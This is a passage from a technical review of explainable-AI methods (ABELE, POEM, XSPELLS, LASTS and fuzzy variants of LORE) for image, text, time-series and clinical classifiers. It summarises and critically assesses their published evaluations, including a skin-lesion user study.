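ABELE therefore uses the rules to produce images. It samples latent points that satisfy the factual rule, checks them with the discriminator and decodes them into exemplars. Points that satisfy a counterfactual rule become counter-exemplars. For one handwritten nine, the counter-exemplars included a digit with a gap at the top of the loop, which the black box classified as a four, and one with a thinner lower part, which it classified as a seven. ABELE can also decode a series of points between z and a counter-exemplar to show the image gradually changing into the other class.

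### The saliency map

The last part of the explanation is a saliency map, an image that marks how each pixel relates to the decision. ABELE subtracts each exemplar h̃ from x and takes the median difference at every pixel i:

s[i] = median of (x[i] − h̃[i]), over all exemplars h̃

Suppose a pixel has the value 200 in x and the values 190, 60, 205, 195 and 210 in five exemplars. The differences are 10, 140, −5, 5 and −10, and their median is 5. The pixel hardly varies within the class, so the map colours it yellow, which means it must stay the same. Red marks areas that appear only in the exemplars, and blue marks areas that appear only in x. Both can change without affecting the decision. In the published examples, a boot could have a higher neck and a coat could lose the gap between its sleeves and body.

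The calculation does not fully support this reading of yellow. A pixel can stay the same in every exemplar because the black box's output depends on it, or because the decoder never changes it. For instance, the background of a digit is yellow too. The red and blue areas are also uncertain, because the autoencoder does not rebuild images exactly, which causes some of the differences on the map. On MNIST test images, the typical error per pixel was about 44 on a scale from 0 to 255.

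### Tests on digits, clothes and photographs

Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The black boxes were random forests and convolutional neural networks. The forests classified 97%, 87% and 46% of the test images correctly, and the networks 99%, 92% and 92%. The autoencoders learned from 80% of each test set, which left 2,000 images for evaluating the explanations.

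ABELE's tree had higher fidelity than LIME's linear model for the random forests on all three data sets, but LIME's model scored slightly higher for the neural networks. The paper's general conclusion that ABELE's surrogate is more faithful than LIME's therefore holds only for the forests. ABELE's scores did vary much less from image to image. Like the fidelity tests on tabular data, this test has the weakness that it scored each method on its own neighbours.

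To test stability, Guidotti and colleagues added random black and white specks to the images and compared the saliency maps before and after. The score divides the change in the map by the change in the image, so lower is better. These are the averages for the neural networks:

| Data set | ABELE | Gradient saliency | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.380 | 0.393 | 0.776 | 0.726 | 1.485 |
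| Fashion-MNIST | 0.455 | 0.415 | 0.554 | 0.908 | 1.616 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.575 | 0.468 | 0.561 | 0.957 | 1.898 |

LIME's maps changed more than three times as much as ABELE's. Guidotti and colleagues name integrated gradients and a related method as the best performers, but their results show plain gradient saliency doing best on two data sets and ABELE doing best on MNIST. The gradient methods need access to a neural network's internals, so they cannot explain a random forest. When the black boxes were random forests, ABELE scored between 0.37 and 0.52, and LIME scored about 1.46.

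Guidotti and colleagues attribute ABELE's stability to the autoencoder, since autoencoders are also good at removing noise from images. A stable map may therefore reflect how the autoencoder smooths its input more than how the black box behaves.

The usefulness of ABELE's exemplars was tested with a simple program rather than human participants. The program gave each new image the class of the most similar example in a small set. With one to four examples, ABELE's exemplars and counter-exemplars led to more correct answers than real images chosen by two standard selection methods, MMD and k-medoids. With more examples, ABELE's set began to cause misclassifications, and MMD did better. The test shows that a few exemplars can represent a class well, but not that they help a person understand a decision.

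Another test masked the pixels that each explainer rated least important and checked whether the black box kept its decision. ABELE did best on CIFAR-10 with every masking colour. On MNIST it was among the best with grey or white masks but did poorly with black ones, so the ranking depends partly on an arbitrary choice of colour.

### Skin lesions

Metta and colleagues applied ABELE to skin lesion classification, using 25,331 images from a 2019 competition run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. The black box, a deep neural network called a ResNet, distinguished eight kinds of lesion. Its average recall over the eight classes was 0.838 on images the team had held back, but only 0.488 on the competition's official test set. The team suggests that lesions of other kinds in the official set may have lowered the score.

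The original autoencoder failed on these images because of mode collapse, meaning that it kept producing the same few pictures. The team replaced it with one that grows during training. The new network first learns to rebuild images of 7 by 7 pixels, then repeatedly gains layers and moves to images twice as wide and high, until it reaches 224 by 224. This lets it learn the general shape of a lesion before the details.

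They also added noise to the training images, so that the autoencoder had to learn to restore them rather than copy its input. The discriminator examined whole batches and could reject those whose members were too similar. They also enlarged the latent space to 256 features. After these changes, the reconstruction error ranged from 0.08 for the most common class to 0.24 for the rarest. *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, a follow-up, acknowledges that faithful explanations are still difficult for complex or rare lesions on which the classifier has low confidence.

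Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Improving trust and confidence in medical skin lesion diagnosis*, report an online survey with 156 participants, about a quarter of whom had completed studies in medicine or dermatology. The survey had ten cases, and each case had four parts:

- Participants chose between two diagnoses for an unlabelled image, with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars to help them.
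- They saw an image with the classifier's diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
- They rated their confidence again after seeing ABELE's explanation.
- They rated how much the explanation had helped and how far they trusted it.

Participants could skip cases, and the analysis includes anyone who completed at least one. (The preprint, Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, gives a higher minimum of 27% of the questionnaire.)

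Participants chose the right diagnosis from two options 82% of the time, and those with medical training did so 91% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Metta and colleagues take these results as evidence that the explanations help people, especially experts. But every participant saw the explanations, so the survey does not measure how well they would have done without them.

Average confidence in the classifier rose from 67.7 to 77.1 after the explanations. In the sixth case, however, the team deliberately showed a wrong diagnosis with an equally misleading explanation. The table compares this case with the average of the nine correct cases, calculated from the published figures for each case.

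| Diagnosis shown | Experts before | Experts after | Others before | Others after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (nine cases) | 73.2 | 80.7 | 68.9 | 77.1 |
| Wrong (one case) | 39.2 | 61.8 | 54.4 | 76.3 |

Confidence rose almost three times as much for the wrong diagnosis as for the correct ones. The experts had rightly doubted the wrong diagnosis at first, but the explanation removed much of their doubt. This was a single case, and low ratings have more room to rise, but the result suggests that convincing pictures can increase trust whether or not the diagnosis is correct.

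The experts' confidence in the explanations fell from 78 in the first five cases to 64 in the last four, after they received wrong advice in the sixth. Metta and colleagues conclude that the bad advice reduced the experts' trust, but the images may also explain part of the drop. In the seventh case, right after the bad advice, experts rated their confidence in the diagnosis at 94 before seeing any explanation, and their ratings were much lower only in the eighth and ninth.

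The same article compares ABELE with the patch-based approach. In the deletion test, a program removes the most important pixels first and tracks how quickly the classifier's performance falls. In the insertion test, it adds pixels and tracks how quickly performance rises. These are the averages for 200 images:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.736 | 0.417 |
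| LORE with patches | 0.711 | 0.471 |
| ABELE | 0.461 | 0.748 |

ABELE's lead is large. It can rank pixels individually, which helps it locate the ones that matter, while the other two methods must treat all pixels in a patch alike. However, both tests classify images with missing pixels, which is the kind of unrealistic input ABELE was designed to avoid.

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (2024) tested seven other methods, including LIME and SHAP, on a classifier trained on images from the same archive. It found that the methods revealed biases in the classifier but were not comprehensive enough to make it transparent.

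### Faster explanations from a stored collection

ABELE is slow, taking between 230 and 335 seconds on average per explanation in tests by Russo, Metta and colleagues (*Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios*, 2025). POEM, their successor to ABELE, computes 5,000 ABELE explanations in advance and stores the latent point, neighbourhood and tree of each. For a new image, POEM looks for the nearest stored point with the same class whose neighbourhood contains the new image and whose tree sends both images down the same path. If it finds none, it runs ABELE.

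On MNIST with a random forest, the average time per explanation fell from 301 to 17 seconds. On a set of handwritten letters with a neural network, it fell less, from 299 to 51 seconds, because 28% of the images had no suitable stored explanation. These times exclude the preparation. Computing 5,000 explanations at 301 seconds each takes about 17 days on one machine unless they run in parallel.

POEM also improves the counter-exemplars. It moves a latent feature just past the threshold in the counterfactual rule and checks the resulting image with the discriminator and the black box. If the image fails either check, POEM moves the feature further, up to 40 times, and drops the rule if every attempt fails. For example, if the rule requires f₃ ≥ 0.60 and the image has f₃ = 0.58, POEM tries 0.64, then 0.68 if that fails. Neither LORE nor LORE_sa corrects a failed counterfactual instance in this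 way.

Russo and colleagues describe the explanations as highly stable by design, because POEM always retrieves the same stored rules for the same image. But each stored tree comes from one random neighbourhood, so rebuilding the collection might produce different rules for that image. They tested POEM only on small greyscale images and left a user study to future work.

### Dependence on a second opaque model

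ABELE explains a black box using an autoencoder, which is also an unreadable model. It determines which neighbours the black box classifies, which features the tree can use and which pictures the user sees. Metta and colleagues acknowledge that the method's effectiveness depends on the quality of the encoder and decoder.

One use Guidotti and colleagues had in mind is checking whether a cancer classifier relies on the malignant area or the background, but the autoencoder can make this check unreliable. Suppose a classifier recognises melanomas partly by a ruler that doctors place beside suspicious lesions. If few of the autoencoder's training images contain rulers, the decoder may leave them out of the images it generates, and the tree then has no examples from which to learn the ruler's effect. The saliency map would even mark the ruler as free to change, because it appears in x but not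 in the exemplars.

The discriminator offers limited protection because it scores latent points without checking the decoded image. It is also unreliable on real images. Russo and colleagues set the threshold for accepting generated digits at 0.35, but real MNIST digits had a median score of 0.31 in their tests, so more than half of them would be rejected. This can happen because, as Metta and colleagues explain, the discriminator can do no better than chance if the encoder learns its task perfectly.

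In ABELE, the black box itself classifies every decoded image, and users can see whether an exemplar looks realistic, but they cannot see what the decoder has left out. One of POEM's counter-exemplars looks like trousers, but the black box classified it as a T-shirt. The user cannot tell whether the black box would make this mistake on real images of clothes or only on an odd image from the decoder.

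Metta and colleagues also found that the latent space keeps medically relevant information. After they reduced its 256 features to two, a random forest could still separate melanomas from benign keratoses with 86% accuracy and from moles with 79%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the black box may not use the same information that separates the diagnoses. A more direct check would be to rebuild x with the autoencoder and query the black box on the result. If the class or its probability changed, the autoencoder would have lost something the black box uses, such as the ruler. Guidotti and colleagues do not report this test.

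Several newer methods generate counterfactual images with diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise in small steps. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) lets users control which concepts change and where in the image. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) first locates the region that matters and then alters it, guided by the classifier's gradients. A user who can only query a black box does not have these gradients. Both methods produce changed images instead of rules with thresholds. Their generators are also opaque, and more realistic images would make an unfaithful explanation harder to recognise.

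*Mediffusion* (2024) uses one diffusion model both to classify medical images and to generate counterfactuals, so it needs no second model. It adds noise to an image, then removes it while steering the result towards or away from a diagnosis. Because the generator and the classifier share what they have learned, much of the objection no longer applies. But Mediffusion explains only its own decisions, so a hospital that wanted such explanations would have to replace the classifier it already uses.

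## How does the method work on text and time series?

Text and time series raise the same difficulty as images. A single word or heart monitor reading means little out of context, and changing it at random tends to produce an input that nobody would write or record. LORE_sa treats each word of a text as a feature. Two other methods with authors from the Pisa group, XSPELLS for short texts and LASTS for time series, generate neighbours in a latent space, as ABELE does, but differ in what they show the user.

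### Rules about words

LORE_sa treats a text much as it treats an image divided into patches. Guidotti and colleagues turn each word into a feature that is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing, so the rest of the method runs unchanged. Suppose a black box sorts newsgroup posts (messages to early online discussion groups) by topic and labels one "space". The factual rule might be {orbit present, launch present} → space, and a counterfactual rule might be {orbit absent} → electronics.

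Such rules are easy to read, but like rules about patches they can only describe removals, so a counterfactual rule can never name a word that would change the decision if added. Deleting words also produces broken sentences, on which the black box may behave oddly. LIME also generates its text neighbours by deleting words. Anchors replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech, which at least keeps a well-formed sentence grammatical.

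In *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars*, Lampridis, State and colleagues (2022) apply LIME and Anchors to "Check out this video on youtube", a comment that a random forest classified as spam. LIME gives "check" a weight of 0.39 and "out" 0.31, and no other word gets more than 0.04. Anchors returns a rule that requires "out" and "youtube", with a precision of 100%. The explanations differ on the importance of "youtube", but both can be right because LIME measured the effect of removing words and Anchors measured the effect of replacing them with other words. Neither explanation shows the commenter what an acceptable comment would look like.

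### XSPELLS shows similar sentences

*Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars* (Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2020) introduced XSPELLS, which explains a classifier's decision using whole sentences. Its variational autoencoder encodes each text as a small cloud of points in a latent space instead of a single point. The clouds leave fewer gaps in that space, so a random point is more likely to decode to a meaningful sentence.

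XSPELLS explains the classification of a text x as follows:

1. Encode x as a latent point z, a list of 500 numbers.
2. Draw 600 random latent points and keep the 200 closest to z. If fewer than 40% of them belong to the rarer class, add artificial examples of that class.
3. Decode the points into sentences and classify these with the black box.
4. Fit a decision tree to the latent points, using the black box's classes as labels.
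5. Choose five exemplars, the closest points that share z's leaf and x's class.
6. Choose five counter-exemplars, the closest points outside that leaf with a different class.
7. List the five most frequent words in each group.

For the YouTube comment classified by a neural network, one exemplar invites viewers to check out a playlist, and one counter-exemplar reads "eminem beat eminem in the cross fire". The most frequent words are "check" and "video" in the exemplars and "hi", "cross" and "eminem" in the counter-exemplars. The commenter can infer that the classifier flags invitations to click on something and does not flag remarks about music.

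Each word list comes from only five short sentences, so the lists are less reliable than they look. The exemplar list contains "dubstep", with a relative frequency of 0.04. All frequencies in that list are multiples of 0.04, which suggests about 25 words in total, so "dubstep" probably occurred once.

The sentences can also differ from x in several ways at once. Lampridis and colleagues illustrate the method with an insult about a brown fox that the black box classifies as hate speech. The counter-exemplars are compliments about cats, and the lists of distinguishing words include "fox" and "cat" as well as the insults and compliments. Readers will guess that the animal is irrelevant, but only because they know what hate speech is. If the topic were less familiar, or the classifier did rely on the word "fox", they could not tell from the explanation which difference mattered.

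The tree has much less influence in XSPELLS than in LORE, and mainly narrows the choice of exemplars. A neighbour in z's leaf normally has x's class, so nearly every neighbour with a different class lies outside the leaf. XSPELLS could therefore choose almost the same counter-exemplars without a tree, by taking the closest sentences that the black box classifies differently. An advantage for the user is that the class of every sentence shown comes from the black box itself. By contrast, in 2018 the black box did not assign the predicted class to four in ten of LORE's counterfactual instances.

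### Choosing counter-exemplars that differ from one another

The five closest counter-exemplars may be near-copies of one another. The 2022 version of XSPELLS therefore looks for a set S that maximises this function:

h(S) = (number of distinct points among the k nearest neighbours of the members of S) − λ · (sum of the members' distances from z)

The first part rewards counter-exemplars from different regions of the latent space, and the second penalises distance from the original text. Lampridis and colleagues use k = 5, counting each point as one of its own neighbours, and set λ to 1/(2d₀), where d₀ is the distance of the closest candidate.

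Suppose the closest candidate, A, is at a distance of 0.2, so λ is 2.5. A alone scores 5 − 2.5 · 0.2 = 4.5. Candidate B is at 0.22 but shares four of its five neighbours with A, so it adds 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. Candidate C is at 0.4 and shares none, so it adds 5 − 1 = 4. The new function therefore selects C second, whereas selection by distance would take B.

Finding the best set would require comparing a very large number of combinations, so XSPELLS adds one candidate at a time and doubles the distance penalty while choosing. The resulting set's score is provably at least half the best set's neighbour count, minus that set's full penalty.

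### Which text does XSPELLS explain?

XSPELLS generates neighbours of the latent point z rather than of x itself, and z may decode to a rather different text. Lampridis and colleagues measure this reconstruction error as the cosine distance between the word counts of the original and rebuilt texts, giving more weight to rare words. An error of 0 means the texts have the same words in the same proportions, and 1 means they have no words in common.

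Researchers tested XSPELLS with three autoencoders in 2022. The first was trained on the same texts that XSPELLS would explain, which they call the best case. The second had the same design but was trained on other texts from the same source. The third was Optimus, which had already been trained on a large collection of Wikipedia text and which they then adjusted to each data set.

| Data set | Trained on the texts to be explained | Trained on other texts | Optimus |
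|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Film reviews | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| YouTube spam | 0.41 | – | 0.76 |
| Political statements | 0.59 | – | 0.92 |
| Questions | 0.33 | – | 0.80 |

A developer debugging a classifier on a fixed set of texts can realistically use an autoencoder of the first kind, but a website that has to explain its decision on a newly posted comment cannot. On three of the five data sets, the rebuilt versions of new texts shared almost no words with the originals.

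Lampridis and colleagues reply that Optimus produces texts with similar meanings in different words. That may be true of some sentences, but their measure compares only words, so it can't confirm this. The 2020 paper reports errors of 0.26 and 0.59 on the first two data sets, almost exactly the best-case values, although it describes an autoencoder trained on separate texts. The later article does not explain why the same setup then gave an error of 0.95.

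A poor reconstruction can reverse the explanation. With Optimus and the random forest, the exemplars for the YouTube comment express interest in songs and the counter-exemplars look like spam. The article attributes this to a misclassification by the forest. But Anchors explained why the same forest classified the comment as spam, and the forest's decision cannot depend on which autoencoder the explainer uses. The more likely cause is the method's definition of the neighbourhood, which compares each neighbour's class with the class of the reconstructed text instead of the original. If the forest did not classify the reconstructed comment as spam, XSPELLS explained that decision instead of the decision on the original comment.

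The program could detect such cases with one extra query, by classifying the rebuilt text. If the class differed from x's, the program could withhold the explanation or encode the text again.

### The comparison with LIME

The 2020 experiments used 5,593 tweets labelled as hate speech or neutral and 10,660 short film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The 2022 article added 1,778 YouTube comments, 12,788 statements by politicians and others that fact-checkers had rated, and 5,891 questions sorted by type. All five tasks had two classes. The black boxes were random forests of 100 trees and neural networks with an LSTM layer, which reads a text in order. In the 2022 article, the black boxes' accuracy ranged from 0.59 on the political statements to 0.92 on hate speech and YouTube spam.

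XSPELLS had a fidelity between 0.97 and 0.99 throughout. LIME's fidelity was lower, but the two papers give very different figures for it on the data sets they share:

| Data set and black box | XSPELLS, both papers | LIME, 2020 | LIME, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, random forest | 0.97–0.98 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Hate speech, neural network | 0.97–0.98 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Film reviews, random forest | 0.97–0.98 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
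| Film reviews, neural network | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.21 |

The 2022 figures for LIME are hard to believe as rates of agreement. With two classes, a surrogate that agreed with the black box on only 21% of inputs would agree on 79% if its answers were reversed. LIME's software also reports how well its linear model fits the black box's probabilities. That score can easily be this low, and the article may have used it by mistake, though this is a guess. The 2020 figures seem safer to use, and in them XSPELLS scores higher than LIME on the film reviews by less than 0.1.

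XSPELLS's own setup nearly guarantees its high fidelity score. Its tree separates 200 points using 500 latent features, and scikit-learn's default settings let a tree split until every leaf contains a single class. Such a tree can match any labels on its training points, even random ones. It should score exactly 1 on them, so some unreported detail must explain why the score is 0.01 to 0.03 lower. Even on a harder test, the tree's fidelity would reveal little about the explanation, because the user never sees the tree.

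Lampridis and colleagues tested stability with a ratio they call coherence. For a text x and its tenth-closest text, they divide the difference between the explanations by the distance between the texts, then compare the result with the same quantity for x and its closest text. The ideal ratio is 1. In their 2022 article, XSPELLS scored between 1.09 and 1.33 and LIME between 1.05 and 1.17. They call the methods comparable in the abstract but report in the results section that XSPELLS is slightly worse, with a significant difference in most cases.

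The ratio is a weak test for both methods because it can be close to ideal even when no two explanations share a word. For example, if the closest text is at a distance of 0.90 and the tenth-closest at 0.95, which is plausible for short texts with few words in common, the ratio for such explanations is (1/0.95)/(1/0.90) ≈ 0.95. It also doesn't measure whether XSPELLS gives the same answer when it runs twice on one text.

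Neither paper includes a user study, and both list one as necessary future work. As a substitute, a simple program assigned x the class of the most similar sentence among the exemplars and counter-exemplars. It reproduced the black box's decision more often with XSPELLS's sentences than with randomly chosen training texts, especially when it had only one or two sentences per class. Random texts are a weak baseline because they can be about anything, while XSPELLS selects sentences close to x. Real texts similar to x would have been a fairer comparison.

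The method is also restricted to short texts, because the input to the first two autoencoders has one number for every combination of a position in the text and a word in the vocabulary. For the political statements, with at most 67 words and a vocabulary of 5,319, the input has 356,373 numbers. A newspaper article of 1,000 words would need more than five million.

*Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) found XSPELLS's explanations uninformative on its examples, with generic words and sentences. It attributes this to simple random sampling in the latent space, which it says produces neighbourhoods that lack either variety or closeness to the original. The synthetic texts from its own method have more in common with each other. For one review, its explanation shows that the decision changes with the word "bland", which avoids the confusion between insults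 and animals in the fox example. The paper presents a competing method and the cases are selected, but its criticism is consistent with the large reconstruction errors.

### Shapelets

A time series is a list of measurements taken at equal intervals, such as a heart recording. A rule about individual measurements, such as {value 57 > 0.8}, has the same fault as a rule about pixels, since it may fail if the heartbeat starts slightly later. LASTS (local agnostic subsequence-based time series explainer) uses rules about shapes instead.

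A shapelet is a short stretch of a time series that helps to tell classes apart, wherever in the series it occurs. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on TimeSeries Data* (2021) describes shapelets as the subsequences most representative of a class, but a representative subsequence may not help a classifier. For example, the main peak of a heartbeat is typical of healthy recordings and of many unhealthy ones, so its presence would not distinguish them.

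*Shapelet-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series* (2022) describes the usual way to find shapelets. A program takes every stretch of a chosen length from the data as a candidate. It slides each candidate along every series and records the smallest distance it finds, then keeps the candidates whose distances separate the classes best. For a candidate s and a series x, the distance is:

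dist(s, x) = the minimum of d(s, w), over all stretches w of x with the same length as s

Take a dip with the values (5, 2, 5), a spike with the values (5, 9, 5), and the recording (5, 6, 5, 3, 5, 5, 6). Each shape has five possible positions. The dip fits best on the stretch (5, 3, 5), at a distance of 1. The spike fits best on (5, 6, 5), at a distance of 3. If a shape counts as present when its distance is below 1.5, the recording contains the dip but not the spike. A tree fitted to such features could give these rules:

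- **Factual rule:** {contains the dip, does not contain the spike} → normal
- **Counterfactual rule:** {contains the dip, contains the spike} → abnormal

A doctor can check both rules by looking at the two shapes drawn over the recording. Raising the second value from 6 to 8 would bring the spike within a distance of 1 and satisfy the counterfactual rule.

Whether a series "contains" a shapelet depends on a distance threshold, which the reader can't see on the plot. A spike at a distance of 1.4 counts as present and one at 1.6 as absent. LASTS uses the same threshold for all shapelets and chooses it by testing how accurate the resulting tree is. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) instead keeps the distances as numbers. Its example tree for Italian electricity demand, trained on 67 series of 24 values each, splits on the distances to two shapelets,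 with a separate threshold for each.

Rules of this kind also don't specify when a shapelet occurs. For example, a classifier might distinguish households with a peak in demand at 8 in the morning from those with the same peak at 8 in the evening. Both contain the same shapelet, so a rule about its presence can't describe the difference unless the shapelet is long enough to include what else happens around the peak.

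### How LASTS works

*Explaining Any Time Series Classifier* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) introduced LASTS with two trees. LASTS uses the first, which works on latent features as in ABELE, to select exemplars and counter-exemplars. It then decodes these into time series and fits the second tree to them, using shapelets as features. The user sees the second tree's rules.

In 2023, Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer*, simplified this to one tree and extended the method to series with several simultaneous signals. The new version explains a series x as follows:

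1. Encode x as a latent point z with a variational autoencoder.
2. Draw 10,000 latent points around z, decode them and classify them with the black box.
3. If any have a different class from z, store them, halve the width of the search and repeat step 2. Stop when all 10,000 have the same class.
4. Take the stored point closest to z as the nearest counter-exemplar.
5. Draw 500 points around this counter-exemplar, decode and classify them, and balance the classes.
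6. Record which subsequences each decoded series contains.
7. Fit a decision tree to these records and read off the rules.

LASTS centres the neighbourhood on the counter-exemplar, so z lies at its edge. Laugel and colleagues also centred their sample on the boundary, but their search grew outwards from x, while LASTS starts wide and works inwards. A four-round LASTS search needs 40,000 queries, fewer than the 100,000 candidates that LORE_sa scores.

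One of the ways to draw the points corrects a flaw in simple random sampling. The latent features of the training data follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Adding random noise of width θ raises the variance to 1 + θ², so many of the new points lie in regions where the decoder has had little training. The corrected formula, with u standing for the noise, is:

z′ = (z + θu) / √(1 + θ²)

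The division brings the variance back to 1 but also pulls the sample towards the middle of the latent space. If a latent feature of z is 2 and θ is 2, the sample is centred on 2/√5 ≈ 0.89. As the search narrows to θ = 0.25, the centre moves back to 1.94.

Spinnato and colleagues demonstrate LASTS on artificial series of 128 values with three shapes, called cylinder, bell and funnel. The autoencoder compresses each series into only two numbers. For one bell, the factual rule is that the series contains a certain rising pattern, and the counterfactual rule is that without this pattern it would not be a bell. The counterfactual rule does not specify whether the series would become a cylinder or a funnel, because LASTS merges all other classes into one before it fits the tree.

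The user also receives the exemplars, the counter-exemplars and a saliency map. The map is the absolute difference between the rebuilt x and the nearest counter-exemplar at each point in time. It shows where a change would alter the decision, whereas ABELE's map compares x with exemplars of its own class and shows what can vary freely. Because the map depends on a single counter-exemplar, another at nearly the same distance could highlight a different part of the series.

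### How well the rules match the classifier

Spinnato and colleagues compared several versions of LASTS on four data sets, with a ResNet and a nearest-neighbour classifier as black boxes. Some versions used shapelets, and the others used SAX, which cuts a series into equal intervals, averages each one and replaces each average with a letter. If a stands for low, b for medium and c for high, the series (2, 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 9, 9) cut into four intervals becomes "aabc", where the pattern "abc" represents a steady rise.

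Their measure of fidelity is the hit rate. These are averages over the eight combinations of data set and black box, calculated from the published figures:

| How LASTS draws the neighbours | Shapelets | SAX patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (2020 version) | 0.99 | – |
| Simple random noise | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Corrected noise | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Uniform sphere | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Corrected noise for the search, then a uniform sphere | 0.94 | 0.99 |
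| One global tree, no neighbours | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Among the shapelet versions, the old genetic algorithm did better than all four new ways of drawing neighbours. The new version's good results therefore seem to come from SAX, but the table doesn't include SAX with the genetic algorithm, which would test this. With only 28 to 50 series in each data set, differences of 0.01 are too small to be meaningful.

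LASTS's lead over the global tree is also less impressive than it looks. Its tree only has to predict whether or not a series belongs to x's class, so a tree that always predicted x's class would have a perfect hit rate. The global tree can't get a perfect hit rate by always predicting the same class. LASTS's balanced neighbourhoods should prevent such trivial trees, but the hit rate alone can't confirm that they do.

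Spinnato and colleagues report a test that was missing for ABELE. They rebuilt the test series of 15 data sets with the autoencoder and checked whether the black box, a fast classifier called Rocket, still gave them the same class. It did for between 91% and 100% of the series. This is much better than the reconstruction of new texts in XSPELLS, partly because Spinnato and colleagues enlarged the latent space until agreement reached at least 90%.

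The rebuilt series may lack something the black box uses, even if its class is unchanged. The autoencoder removes irregular noise from the artificial bells, which makes their shape easier to see. In a heart recording, a similar irregularity could be the symptom the classifier relies on, and if the autoencoder removed it, no rule could include it.

### Sentences without rules, or rules about shapes

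XSPELLS and LASTS handle unnamed latent features in opposite ways. XSPELLS leaves its rules in the latent space and shows only the sentences, so the reader has to work out what they have in common. LASTS fits its tree to features that people can see, so it gives a definite statement, but that statement can be wrong if the tree imitates the black box badly. Fidelity therefore matters more for LASTS than for XSPELLS.

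Lampridis and colleagues would like to add rules to XSPELLS but consider it hard to decode latent rules into rules about texts. The approach used in LASTS may be easier because it avoids this translation. It discards the latent features after decoding and fits a new tree. XSPELLS could do the same with its 200 decoded sentences, using the presence of each word as a feature, and might return {check present} → spam. Unlike LORE_sa's rules about words, such a rule could also name words that are missing from the original text. However, most words occur in only a few of the sentences, so the tree would have little evidence for each split.

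Later work on time series has moved towards patterns that are easier to describe. *MASCOTS* (Płudowski, Spinnato and colleagues, 2025) presents symbolic counterfactuals for any time series classifier. *LOMATCE* describes a series by events such as rises, falls, peaks and troughs, which a reader can understand without a plot. It creates neighbours by randomly perturbing segments of the original series and, like LIME, gives more weight to the neighbours closest to the original. This method needs no autoencoder, but the perturbed series may be unrealistic.

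## How has the method been adapted to fuzzy, multi-label and clinical data?

The 2018 version of LORE works only with classifiers that take a row of numbers and categories as input and output one of two classes. Much medical data does not have this form, because a blood value can be "high" to some degree, a patient can have several diseases at once, and a clinical history is a sequence of visits. Research groups in Tarragona and Pisa have changed how the method generates neighbours, fits the tree and extracts rules from it so that it can handle such data.

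### Neighbours for fuzzy attributes

In fuzzy logic, a value has a membership degree between 0 and 1 in each category. For example, one fuzzy classifier for diabetic patients uses HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. It gives an HbA1c of 9 a membership degree of 0.8 in "more than 9", 0.2 in "8 to 9" and 0 in all lower categories.

LORE can query a fuzzy classifier like any other black box, but its genetic algorithm ignores the classifier's fuzzy categories. Guided-LORE, an earlier method from the Tarragona group, replaced the genetic algorithm with a search that raises or lowers a value by a fixed step. A fixed step works badly if the categories differ in width, because it can skip a narrow category and stay inside a wide one.

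*Contextualized LORE for Fuzzy Attributes* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2021) introduced C-LORE-F, which derives its steps from the fuzzy categories. It divides each attribute into zones, with borders where two categories overlap equally and where a membership degree reaches or leaves its maximum. In the paper's example, a value of 22 lies in the zone from 20 to 25. Its two neighbouring values are the midpoints of the adjacent zones, 17.5 for the zone from 15 to 20 and 32.5 for the zone from 25 to 40.

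The search starts at x, changes one attribute at a time and always continues from the candidate closest to x. When the black box gives a candidate a different class, the search has crossed the decision boundary and stops in that direction. To find neighbours of the other class, C-LORE-F starts a second search from the closest real case with a different class. Unlike LORE, it therefore needs a set of real cases.

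C-LORE-F also limits how each attribute can change. Sex stays fixed, age can only rise, years until retirement can only fall, and weight can go either way. These limits are meant to prevent rules that require impossible changes, such as becoming ten years younger. LORE_sa removes such rules after fitting the tree, whereas C-LORE-F avoids generating the neighbours that would lead to them.

These limits don't fully prevent impossible advice, because they apply to each search separately. Suppose x is a man and the closest real case with a different class is a woman. If each search keeps only neighbours of its own class, as the paper describes, the neighbours in one class are all men and those in the other are all women. The tree can then separate the classes by sex alone, even if the black box ignores sex. Its fidelity would be perfect, and its counterfactual rule would require the man to be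 a woman.

Maaroof and colleagues tested C-LORE-F on the Adult and German datasets and on a private dataset of 2,323 diabetic patients. With a fuzzy random forest as the black box, the local tree and the black box agreed on 58% of C-LORE-F's counterfactual instances and 43% of LORE's. With a single fuzzy decision tree as the black box, the figures were 41% for C-LORE-F and 45% for LORE. Guided-LORE reached 50% on this measure, although the paper describes C-LORE-F's weaker scores as very close to the best. The 58% is also no better than LORE's 2018 result on other black boxes.

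### Rules that hold by degree

C-LORE-F still fits an ordinary decision tree with sharp thresholds. Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues (2022), in *Fuzzy-LORE*, kept its neighbours but replaced the tree with a fuzzy one, whose branches are the same categories that the black box uses. An instance can follow several branches at once, each to a different degree. Every branch is a rule with a confidence score:

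confidence = (lowest membership degree among the rule's conditions) × (support of the rule)

Support measures how reliably the premise leads to the rule's class among the synthetic neighbours. The tree predicts the class of the rule with the highest confidence.

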